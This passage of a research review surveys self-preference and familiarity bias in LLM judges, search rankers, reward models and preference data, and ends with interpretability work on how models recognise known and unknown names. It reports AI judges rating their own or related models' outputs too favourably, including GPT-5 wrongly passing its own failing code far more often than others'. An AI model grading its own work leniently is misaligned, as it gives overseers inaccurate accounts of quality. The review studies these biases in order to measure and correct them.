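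Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity, for the six judges whose perplexities they could compute. Four of these judges favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own replies about as often as they chose other models' replies. The researchers conclude that perplexity is the essence of the bias.

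One of the six, a model from the OpenAssistant project, fits this conclusion badly. It favoured predictable replies more strongly than people did, and its own replies were more predictable to it than others' were, so it should have shown self-preference, but its self-preference score was slightly negative. GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, was not among the six.

### Telling favouritism from quality

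GPT-4's score of 0.520 also depends on how often its replies were better. In the pairs that included its replies, people preferred GPT-4's reply 1,960 times and the other one only 278 times. Suppose people mislabelled 5% of these pairs and a perfect judge then assessed them. About 103 of the 278 recorded losses would really be wins, so the judge would agree with 63% of the recorded losses and over 99% of the recorded wins. It would score about 0.36 despite having no bias. People may well mislabel more than 5% of such pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.520 was favouritism.

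Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the general problem as an equation:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(quality gap + bias)

A judge may often choose its own answers because they are better, because it is biased, or both. Chen and colleagues therefore take the rate at which a judge chose its own answers and subtract the rate at which a panel of three other models chose the same answers. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B did not favour its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's: it chose them 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose them 54.5% of the time. Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so comparing Qwen with Llama alone would suggest favouritism.

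Subtracting the panel's rate works less well for weak judges, because a judge that picks at random still chooses its own answers half the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, exceeded the panel's rate by 41.7 percentage points, while the 14B version exceeded it by 2.1. Random picking alone would produce a gap of 42 points if the small model's answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs that Chen and colleagues checked.

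### Four judges from four families

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference, a judge's extra support for answers from models in its own family. They used four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge scored its own answers. Each of the four judges compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, they counted that pair of answers as a tie.

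The table shows why it is misleading to measure a judge's bias by comparing its support for its own model family with its support for others. Support is the average share of comparisons an answer wins, with ties counted as half.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for the other families | Average support for this family from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
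| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Qwen's judge and Yi's judge each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Comparing only the first two columns makes Qwen's judge look very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi's judge look fair, because it doesn't account for how the other judges rated each family. They also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

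The algebra behind the correction is short. Suppose a judge's support for a family is 50% plus the family's general strength plus any extra that this judge gives it. Strengths are measured from the average, so they add up to zero across the four families, and the other three average minus one third of the family's own strength. The extras balance in the same way across families and across judges. The two comparisons therefore give:

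own judge's support − its support for other families = 4/3 × (strength + extra)

own judge's support − other judges' support for this family = 4/3 × extra

The strength term appears only in the first comparison. Across the four families, the results of that comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with a measure of answer quality. The second comparison showed a lift for every family, from about 3 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 points.

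The correction removes a family's general strength, but differences in the judges' skill can still affect the result. A judge that couldn't tell good answers from bad would give every family 50%, which is almost exactly what Yi's judge gave Yi. A judge better than the others at spotting good answers would rate a strong family like Qwen higher without favouring it. Dropping Qwen's judge does reduce the average lift, from 6.7 points to 3.7. Gemma's lift is harder to explain by skill. The other judges gave Gemma about 46%, so a more skilled judge would have given it less than that and an unskilled one 50%, but Gemma's own judge gave it 54.3%.

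Awuni and colleagues also checked whether differences in quality could explain the effect. It barely changed when they controlled for answer quality, length and style, or for the choices of two human annotators. The annotators did not know which models had written the answers, and they agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. These checks make it unlikely that the related models' answers were better, although the annotators' disagreements show that their choices were a noisy standard.

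A lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking from AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark that uses a model as the judge. This comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things. A more direct test compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one candidate. The outcome changed for 18.5% of pairs.

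Reversing the order of the answers also changed the judges' choices in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for Gemma's judge. Random mistakes can't easily explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently each time, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, they will differ with probability q² + (1 − q)². With q = 0.88, this gives about 79%, close to the rate for Gemma's judge. Counting these reversals as ties keeps position effects from being mistaken for family preference, but it also hides any real family preference in those pairs.

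### How much of the lift goes with likelihood

Awuni and colleagues computed how likely each answer was under each judge. Answers from the judge's own model family were much more predictable, with a mean log probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for the others. These values correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

A regression then predicted support for an answer from whether it came from the judge's model family, controlling for quality, style and length. Sharing a family added 0.299 to the log-odds, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Adding the answer's likelihood advantage over its rival to the regression cut the figure by 61%, to 0.116, which would raise the chance from 50% to about 53%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

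Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that likelihood causes 61% of family preference. In a regression of this kind, adding a predictor can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. A third factor might also make answers from related models both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

The true share could also be higher than 61%, because the measure of likelihood covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. If likelihood caused the whole effect, but 39% of the variation in measured likelihood among answers from the same family was noise, then controlling for measured likelihood in a simple linear model would remove 61% of the effect. But the same drop could occur if judges responded to a family's writing habits and likelihood only reflected those habits. These habits may be especially common in openings, since some models tend to begin by restating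 the question and others with a heading.

### Judges marking work with checkable errors

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks that a computer program can mark. These leave less doubt about who is right than open-ended conversations, where one can always argue that the judge was right and people were wrong. IFEval tests whether a reply follows instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench tests whether code gives the right output. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged whether each answer met each requirement.

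Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly passed requirements that an answer had failed. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures (128 of 337) and an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78. Three of the twelve judges had ratios of about 1 or lower. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only a few were clearly above it.

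GPT-5's high ratio could partly reflect its skill as a programmer, since a strong programmer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in every group except the easiest, where it passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 6 overall, but close to 1 in one group and above 7 in others. How hard the answers were to judge may explain much of GPT-oss-120B's result, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5's.

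Repeated mistakes are another possible explanation. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code and again when it judges it, it will pass the faulty code even if it has no preference for its own work. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three strong models on tests that both models had failed, and GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. This controls for the difficulty of the test, but the two models may have failed for different reasons, and GPT-5 would repeat only its own mistake when judging. Comparing its verdicts on programs that contain the same mistake would help to separate self-preference from repeated mistakes.

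They tested whether familiarity explained self-preference in the nine open-weight judges. For each judge, they sorted all the answers by perplexity and recalculated the ratio for the most predictable quarter. They also asked the judge whether it had written each answer, then split its own answers by its reply. HealthBench, the third task in the table, covers medical conversations and has no program to mark them, so a majority vote of five models served as the standard.

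| Task | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, self-preference persisted even in the most predictable quarter of answers, with a ratio of 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), so perplexity doesn't seem to explain all of it. This evidence is limited because the interval is wide and the judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others within that quarter. The effect nearly disappeared on HealthBench and disappeared completely on IFEval. Few of a judge's own answers fell into the less predictable quarters, so the ratios there are too uncertain to use.

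Recognition separated the LiveCodeBench answers much more clearly. Judges were lenient towards their own code when they recognised it and strict when they did not. But judges may be more likely to say they wrote code that looks correct, and such code is also more likely to pass. Pombal and colleagues split only each judge's own answers this way. It would help to know whether judges are also lenient towards other models' code that they wrongly claim to have written.

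On HealthBench, GPT-5 rated itself 4.6 points too high out of 100 relative to its ratings of the other models, and Gemma 3 4B rated itself 10.9 points too high. Combining judges from different families reduces such effects. In a majority vote of five judges, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to about 4. More reasoning didn't seem to help on IFEval, where GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

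### A preference for English

If judges favour familiar text, they should also favour answers in languages that were common in their training data. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language, and were told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, which indicates a preference for English answers. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always preferred English, but M-Prometheus-14B usually preferred the language of the question.

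Zhou and colleagues then asked whether perplexity explained these preferences. A short exam answer can have high perplexity just because a model would have phrased it differently, so they had each judge answer the question in its own words, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the exam answers in that style, and then computed perplexity only for the words that carried the answer.

The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B favored an English answer more when comparing it with a Chinese answer than with another English one.

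They also compared a regression that predicted preference from perplexity alone with one that also used the language of the answers. Adding language improved the predictions most for less widely used languages such as Yoruba and only a little for Chinese. Language therefore seems to matter beyond perplexity, but the size of its effect is uncertain because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, errors in measuring perplexity would make language look more important than it is. If perplexity reflects only some of the judge's difficulty with Yoruba, the regression may attribute the rest to language.

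Perplexity is hard to compare across languages because a model may split a Yoruba word into many short tokens, and the later ones can be easy to predict once it has seen the first few. The average per token could then be fairly low even if the model understood the sentence poorly. Some of the judges did little better than chance on Yoruba, so they may prefer English partly because they have trouble understanding Yoruba.

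### Cause, quality or recognition

These results fit several explanations of why judges favour predictable text. Likelihood itself may raise the score, as Wataoka and colleagues propose. Predictable answers may also be better answers. Or the judge may recognise its own style, or that of a related model, and score the text accordingly, in which case likelihood would only indicate which model wrote the text.

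Quality alone can't explain self-preference on LiveCodeBench, since the code had failed its tests, but it could explain some of the preference in ordinary conversation. As Awuni and colleagues note, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that some self-preference on tasks with checkable answers reflects better output. A judge may also favor something that people don't. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 began its reply by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. As the judge, GPT-4 rated that reply above a plain list, which people preferred. GPT-4 may have learned to treat such caveats as good practice, which would make it likely both to write them and to rate them highly.

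Changing the style of answers can help test whether their content causes self-preference. Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same lively style and checked that their meaning had hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This suggests that much of the smaller model's preference depended on style. However, the rewriting would have made the answers less predictable to the judge and harder for it to recognise, so we can't tell from this test which of these mattered.

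Recognition and likelihood are difficult to separate because a judge may recognise its own text partly by its likelihood. Text that a model finds unusually easy to predict is quite likely to be its own. The results on LiveCodeBench support recognition as the explanation, because self-preference persisted among the most predictable answers and varied strongly with whether the judge claimed them as its own. Wataoka and colleagues' results support likelihood, because most judges treated their own replies much like other models' replies of equal perplexity. The judges and tasks in these studies differ too much for one result to outweigh the other.

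Awuni and colleagues call for an experiment that changes an answer's predictability but not its quality. In one version, a third model would write several paraphrases of the same answer. Researchers would then select pairs in which one paraphrase is more predictable to one judge and the other is more predictable to a second judge. If each judge consistently preferred the paraphrase that was more predictable to it, general quality couldn't be the reason, because the judges would be choosing different paraphrases from the same pair. Self-recognition would also be an unlikely explanation, since neither judge would have written the text. If the preferences did not follow predictability, the likelihood measured in the earlier audits was probably a proxy for something else.

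### Why most audits use open-weight judges

This experiment would require each judge's token probabilities for the paraphrases, which researchers can compute themselves only for open-weight models. A commercial service that releases probabilities may give them only for the tokens in the reply, and those don't show how predictable the answers in the prompt were to the judge.

Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's likelihoods as a stand-in for GPT-3.5's, and Stureborg and colleagues used an older OpenAI model in place of GPT-4. A stand-in can show whether a judge favours text that is predictable to language models in general. It is less useful for explaining self-preference, which depends on what is unusually predictable to one judge.

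Researchers have left closed models out of tests of whether a judge's self-preference follows its own likelihoods. Awuni and colleagues used only open-weight judges, and Pombal and colleagues left GPT-5 and the two Claude models out of their perplexity test. GPT-5 had by far the highest self-preference on LiveCodeBench, so the largest effect in that study remains unexplained. Researchers can still measure self-preference in closed judges from their verdicts alone, but they can't measure how much of it follows the judge's own likelihoods unless the developers release more token probabilities or run the tests themselves.

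## How training rewards familiar text

Auditing a judge model after training can't show where a preference for predictable text came from. Learning to predict the next token already makes a model likely to write common wording. Developers usually then train it further, on data that may also favour familiar text. For example, people who label search results or compare chatbot replies might choose the smoother ones, and a model trained on their choices could learn to do the same.

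### Search rankers

A search ranker scores how relevant each document is to a query. Many rankers turn the query and the document into lists of numbers, called vectors, and score how closely the vectors match. Developers often start with a small language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, and train it on queries paired with relevant documents. Several of these rankers score a passage rewritten by a large language model higher than the human original, even when the two mean nearly the same thing.

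Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attribute this to perplexity, which they measured by how well BERT predicts each word in a document from the words around it. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, which the rankers tended to score higher.

They then drew a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A document's meaning affects both its perplexity and its true relevance, and true relevance affects the ranker's score. The document's source, a person or a language model, affects its perplexity but not its meaning. They wanted to test the arrow that runs directly from perplexity to the score.

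Since meaning affects both perplexity and the score, a simple correlation can't isolate this arrow. Wang and colleagues therefore used the source as an instrument, a variable that changes the suspected cause and has no other route to the outcome. They first predicted perplexity from the source alone, then predicted the score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, this amounts to a ratio:

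effect of perplexity = (mean score of rewritten text − mean score of human text) / (mean perplexity of rewritten text − mean perplexity of human text)

If rewriting lowered perplexity by 10 and raised the score by 5, the effect would be −0.5 per unit of perplexity. The estimate was negative for 16 of 18 combinations of ranker and document collection, and statistically significant for 10. However, this method attributes the whole difference in score to perplexity, even if rewriting also makes text shorter or more specific and the ranker responds to that.

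Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and the loss's gradient gives how much it would change with a small change in the document's vector. The language modelling loss is lower when a document is more predictable, and the ranking loss is lower when its vector matches the query's. They prove that, under three conditions, the gradients for a relevant document are related entry by entry:

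gradient of ranking loss = K × gradient of language modelling loss

Every entry of K is positive, so a small change that makes the document more predictable also raises its score. The conditions are:

- The averaged vectors of the query and the document point in exactly the same direction.
- The matrix that turns vectors back into words has perpendicular rows of length 1.
- After training as a ranker, the step from words to vectors is still the exact inverse of the step back.

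The proof also simplifies how the model calculates probabilities. Real rankers meet these conditions only roughly, so the proof shows how such a link could arise, but not how strong the link is in practice. Wang and colleagues found that rankers that predict text better usually rank better too, as the theory implies, but this might be because more capable models are better at both.

They corrected the rankers by subtracting the estimated effect:

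corrected score = original score − effect × perplexity

Because the effect is usually negative, this raises the scores of less predictable documents. The estimate comes from 128 examples in a general search collection. In the table, negative numbers mean the ranker placed rewritten text higher, and positive numbers mean it placed human text higher.

| Ranker | General search: before | after | Scientific papers: before | after |
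|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 | 5.9 | −2.9 | 29.2 |
| ANCE | −21.0 | 35.0 | −1.6 | 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 | −10.0 | −1.9 | 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 | −5.3 | −7.0 | 1.6 |

Ranking quality usually fell by less than 2 points. But on scientific papers, where these rankers had little bias to begin with, the correction gave three of them a strong preference for human-written text. A fixed correction, like a fixed reliance on a cue, doesn't adjust when the documents change.

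Later work suggests that the relevance labels are the source of the bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested rankers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with relevant passages labelled. On a similar scale that counts only the top result, Contriever favoured human text on two collections before this training (+19.9 and +17.7) and rewritten text afterwards (−25.5 and −22.6). Another ranker, E5, favoured rewritten text on one collection and human text on the other before this training, and afterwards it favoured rewritten text on both. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the trained rankers themselves and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as chance.

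In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in MS MARCO. Passages labelled relevant had lower perplexity and slightly more specialised vocabulary than the rest, and LLM-rewritten passages differed from human ones in the same two ways. A ranker could therefore learn that low-perplexity text tends to be relevant, much as models fine-tuned on entailment data could learn that common predicates tend to be entailed. The difference in vocabulary also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' assumption that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity.

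Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, perplexity explained only about 0.1% of the variation in five rankers' scores. Most of the variation probably depends on whether a document is about the right subject, so perplexity could still affect which of two versions of the same passage scores higher.

### Human preference data

Developers of chatbots usually begin later training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. They then collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train the model to produce the preferred kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text even when it is no better. They model the reward for a reply as follows:

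reward = true usefulness + α × log-likelihood of the reply + a term that depends only on the prompt

The log-likelihood comes from a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful replies earns a higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They tested whether the more predictable reply was rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs of replies that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. Measuring predictability by mean log probability per token, they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error of 0.07. If α is 0.57, a reply with half the perplexity of the other has about a 60% chance of being rated more helpful.

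Even when two replies are equally correct, the more predictable one may deserve a higher rating because it is clearer, more complete or better organised. Length may also matter, since later tokens in a text tend to be easier to predict and a longer reply may be more helpful. The estimate of α therefore combines any preference for familiar text with the effect of whatever else makes predictable replies helpful.

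The preferred reply was the more predictable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs from four other datasets. Zhang and colleagues couldn't control for correctness there, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

They then derive what a model would learn from a biased reward. During training, developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. Among equally useful replies, the ideal result is:

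new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

The formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole reply, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the mean per token, so one can't put their estimate straight into the formula to predict how much variety a model will lose. Suppose a base model tells two equally good coffee jokes, each 20 tokens long, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If β is 0.1, using the published α of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7 and raises the common joke's share to 94%. Dividing α by 20 to match the formula gives 0.0285, which lowers the exponent to 1.285 and the share to 63%. The shift would be larger for replies that differ more in predictability.

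Repetitive writing could also come from a narrow set of training examples, even if annotators had no preference for typical text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Reward models and common words

Reward models could pick up a typicality bias from the annotators whose choices they learn to predict, or inherit one from the language models they start from. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten open reward models give higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing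 ever?" They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and they suit a question about the greatest thing. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for how positive each word was. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
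|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The control removed most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". Some results may have lost significance because the control works only for words with a sentiment rating, which leaves fewer words to analyse. Even so, the evidence that reward models overvalue common words is much weaker for the two positive questions than it appears without the control.

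Scores also depend on more than frequency. One model scored "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a complex life, above the more common "wonder". Some preference for common words may be reasonable, since a familiar word is often a clearer answer than an obscure synonym.

Single tokens also don't represent well the replies that reward models normally score. Many tokens are fragments of words or code, and a reply of several sentences can use only common words and still be unusual. Christian and colleagues searched for longer replies that score highly, but did not test frequency in them. Their result suggests that frequency can influence a reward model, but doesn't show how much frequency affects the ranking of ordinary answers.

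They suspect that the preference comes from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that base models can pass on preferences. It reports training reward models from different base models, with the preference data controlled for, and traces differences in the values they favour to the base models' log probabilities. However, those differences concern values rather than a shared preference for frequent words.

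### Before and after preference training

Whether later training strengthens the tendency seems to depend on whether the model is writing or judging. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training. They had the model from each stage write about 200 very short stories, then used the other family's base model to measure how predictable the stories were. The table shows their results converted to perplexities.

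| Stage | OLMo-2 stories | Zephyr stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| After preference training | 5.9 | 5.0 |

Later training made the writing more predictable, but all of that change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Human raters' preference for typical text therefore can't directly explain it, though that preference could have had an indirect effect if a preference-trained model wrote the example replies used in fine-tuning. Preference training made the stories easier for each family's own final model to predict, so it may have strengthened a style particular to that family without making the text easier for other models to predict.

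This pattern may not hold for every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training reduced it.

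Training had little measured effect on how the models judged stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed the model from each training stage 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family and recorded the probability it gave to each story being better. With length held fixed, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point after training. The data can't exclude growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on pairs with especially large differences. OLMo-2's base model already favoured predictable stories by two to three points, so training could have doubled that preference without the experiment detecting it.

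The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Zephyr's fine-tuned judge chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time when asked which text was more creative, but chose the story 88% of the time when asked which was better.

The two stories in each ordinary pair came from different training stages, so a judge might have been responding to a change in the writing other than predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to use a single model to build pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but some of the resulting stories contradicted themselves. In one, a river was missing from a map that also showed it. When they instead picked out especially unpredictable stories from an ordinary batch, some of those were broken too.

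The two researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs, without knowing which story was which. The sample is tiny and half the pairs were deliberately extreme, but the result suggests that coherence could account for part of Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α.

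## Whether familiarity tells a model what it knows

Familiarity can affect whether a model answers at all, as well as which answer it gives or prefers. A model that doesn't recognise the name Osorno has a sensible reason to say it knows nothing about Osorno instead of guessing. Text that mentions a name also tends to state facts about it, so a model that has seen a name many times has probably learned some of those facts.

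Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and declining scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. If a model is right about familiar names 90% of the time and about unfamiliar ones 20% of the time, it gains an average of 0.6 points when it answers about a familiar name and loses an average of 2.2 when it answers about an unfamiliar one. With equal numbers of each, the model would average −0.8 points per question if it answered everything and +0.3 if it declined the unfamiliar names.

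The case for calling a model's use of familiarity adaptive may be strongest when the model is judging what it knows. Familiarity then only has to predict what the model has learned, whereas it has to predict something about the world when the model chooses between a famous option and an obscure one.

### Whether models recall more about popular subjects

Giordano and Razniewski tested this premise in *Beyond Questions* (June 2026). They asked three models to list every fact they knew about 600 subjects with Wikipedia articles, and compared the lists with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents per subject. Precision is the share of the model's facts that these sources supported, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model listed. They measured popularity by the number of statements on a subject's Wikidata page, and classed it as low (fewer than 20), middle (20 to 49) or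 high (at least 50).

| Model | Measure | Low popularity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Only DeepSeek V3.2 fits the premise on both measures. Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed with popularity, so popularity would have been little help in deciding when it should answer. GPT-5.4 recalled more about the most popular subjects, but its precision fell. The prompt included an instruction to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects, so GPT-5.4 may have kept its precision high on obscure subjects by listing only high-confidence facts. The 20 documents also cover a smaller share of what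 is known about a famous subject, which could make some true statements look unsupported.

The prompt also affects recall, because it gave 50 to 100 as a possible number of facts for very popular subjects and only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Part of the rise in recall could therefore come from models writing longer lists when they recognised a famous name.

A model that never declines gives a clearer test. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to identify Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities in one sentence each. He sorted the names into ten equal groups by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. A language model judged 6% of Bielik's answers correct in the least viewed group and 68% in the most viewed.

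### Features for known and unknown names

To use familiarity in this way, a model needs some internal signal that it has recognised a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Ferrando and colleagues analysed these with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, so researchers can strengthen it by adding that direction.

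The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. The study therefore measures familiarity by whether the model can recall facts about a name, rather than by the name's popularity or its frequency in the training data.

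For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, so one that worked only for basketball players would not qualify. They also looked for a feature that was more active on unknown names. Both kinds of feature were clearest in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

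As a further check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, as we would expect if the features track what a model has learned.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Without any change, the model refused to answer some. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, while strengthening the "known" feature lowered them slightly. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no part could write to the "unknown" direction. Strengthening the "known" feature also made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

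These experiments show that the features can cause or prevent refusals, but they required changes about twice the usual size of the activations. Too large a change also breaks the text. In one example, increasingly strong steering changed the model's answer about a player's birthplace from "Berlin, Germany" to a refusal, and then to stray characters and a misspelling of the player's name. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the result from the smallest model may overstate how much larger ones rely on such a feature.

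The features also affect recall. When Gemma 2 answers a question about a player, its later layers retrieve facts from the activations at the end of the player's name. They attend to this position more when the name is known. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even for known names. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has learned.

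### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use a similar signal to override a tendency to decline. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The sentence naturally ends with a sport, but the model had no information about which one. In a chat, it said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

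Tracing the model's features suggests how its chat training produced this difference. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user makes a request, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "basketball". When researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

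This account is probably incomplete, because other parts of the model must also affect whether it answers. Switching on the "unknown name" features did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be strong.

### Whether familiarity comes in degrees

Names range from famous to almost unheard of, rather than falling into just "known" and "unknown". Brzezinka tested whether the internal signal follows that range, using 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones that split into similar numbers of tokens. He recorded activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) on them to separate the names with the most page views from the invented ones. If familiarity comes in degrees, the probe's score should rise with page views among the real names.

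The table gives the rank correlation between the two, averaged over the four types of name.

| Model family | Training in Polish | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Polish from the start | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Polish added to an existing model | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | One language among many | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | One language among many | 0 to 0.11 |

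The probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four families, but their scores correlated much more strongly with popularity in the models adapted to Polish. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen3's correlation was only 0.11 with 14 billion parameters. Brzezinka also tested the original models from which two of the PLLuM models were adapted. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence for the effect of Polish training than the differences between families, which also vary in many other ways.

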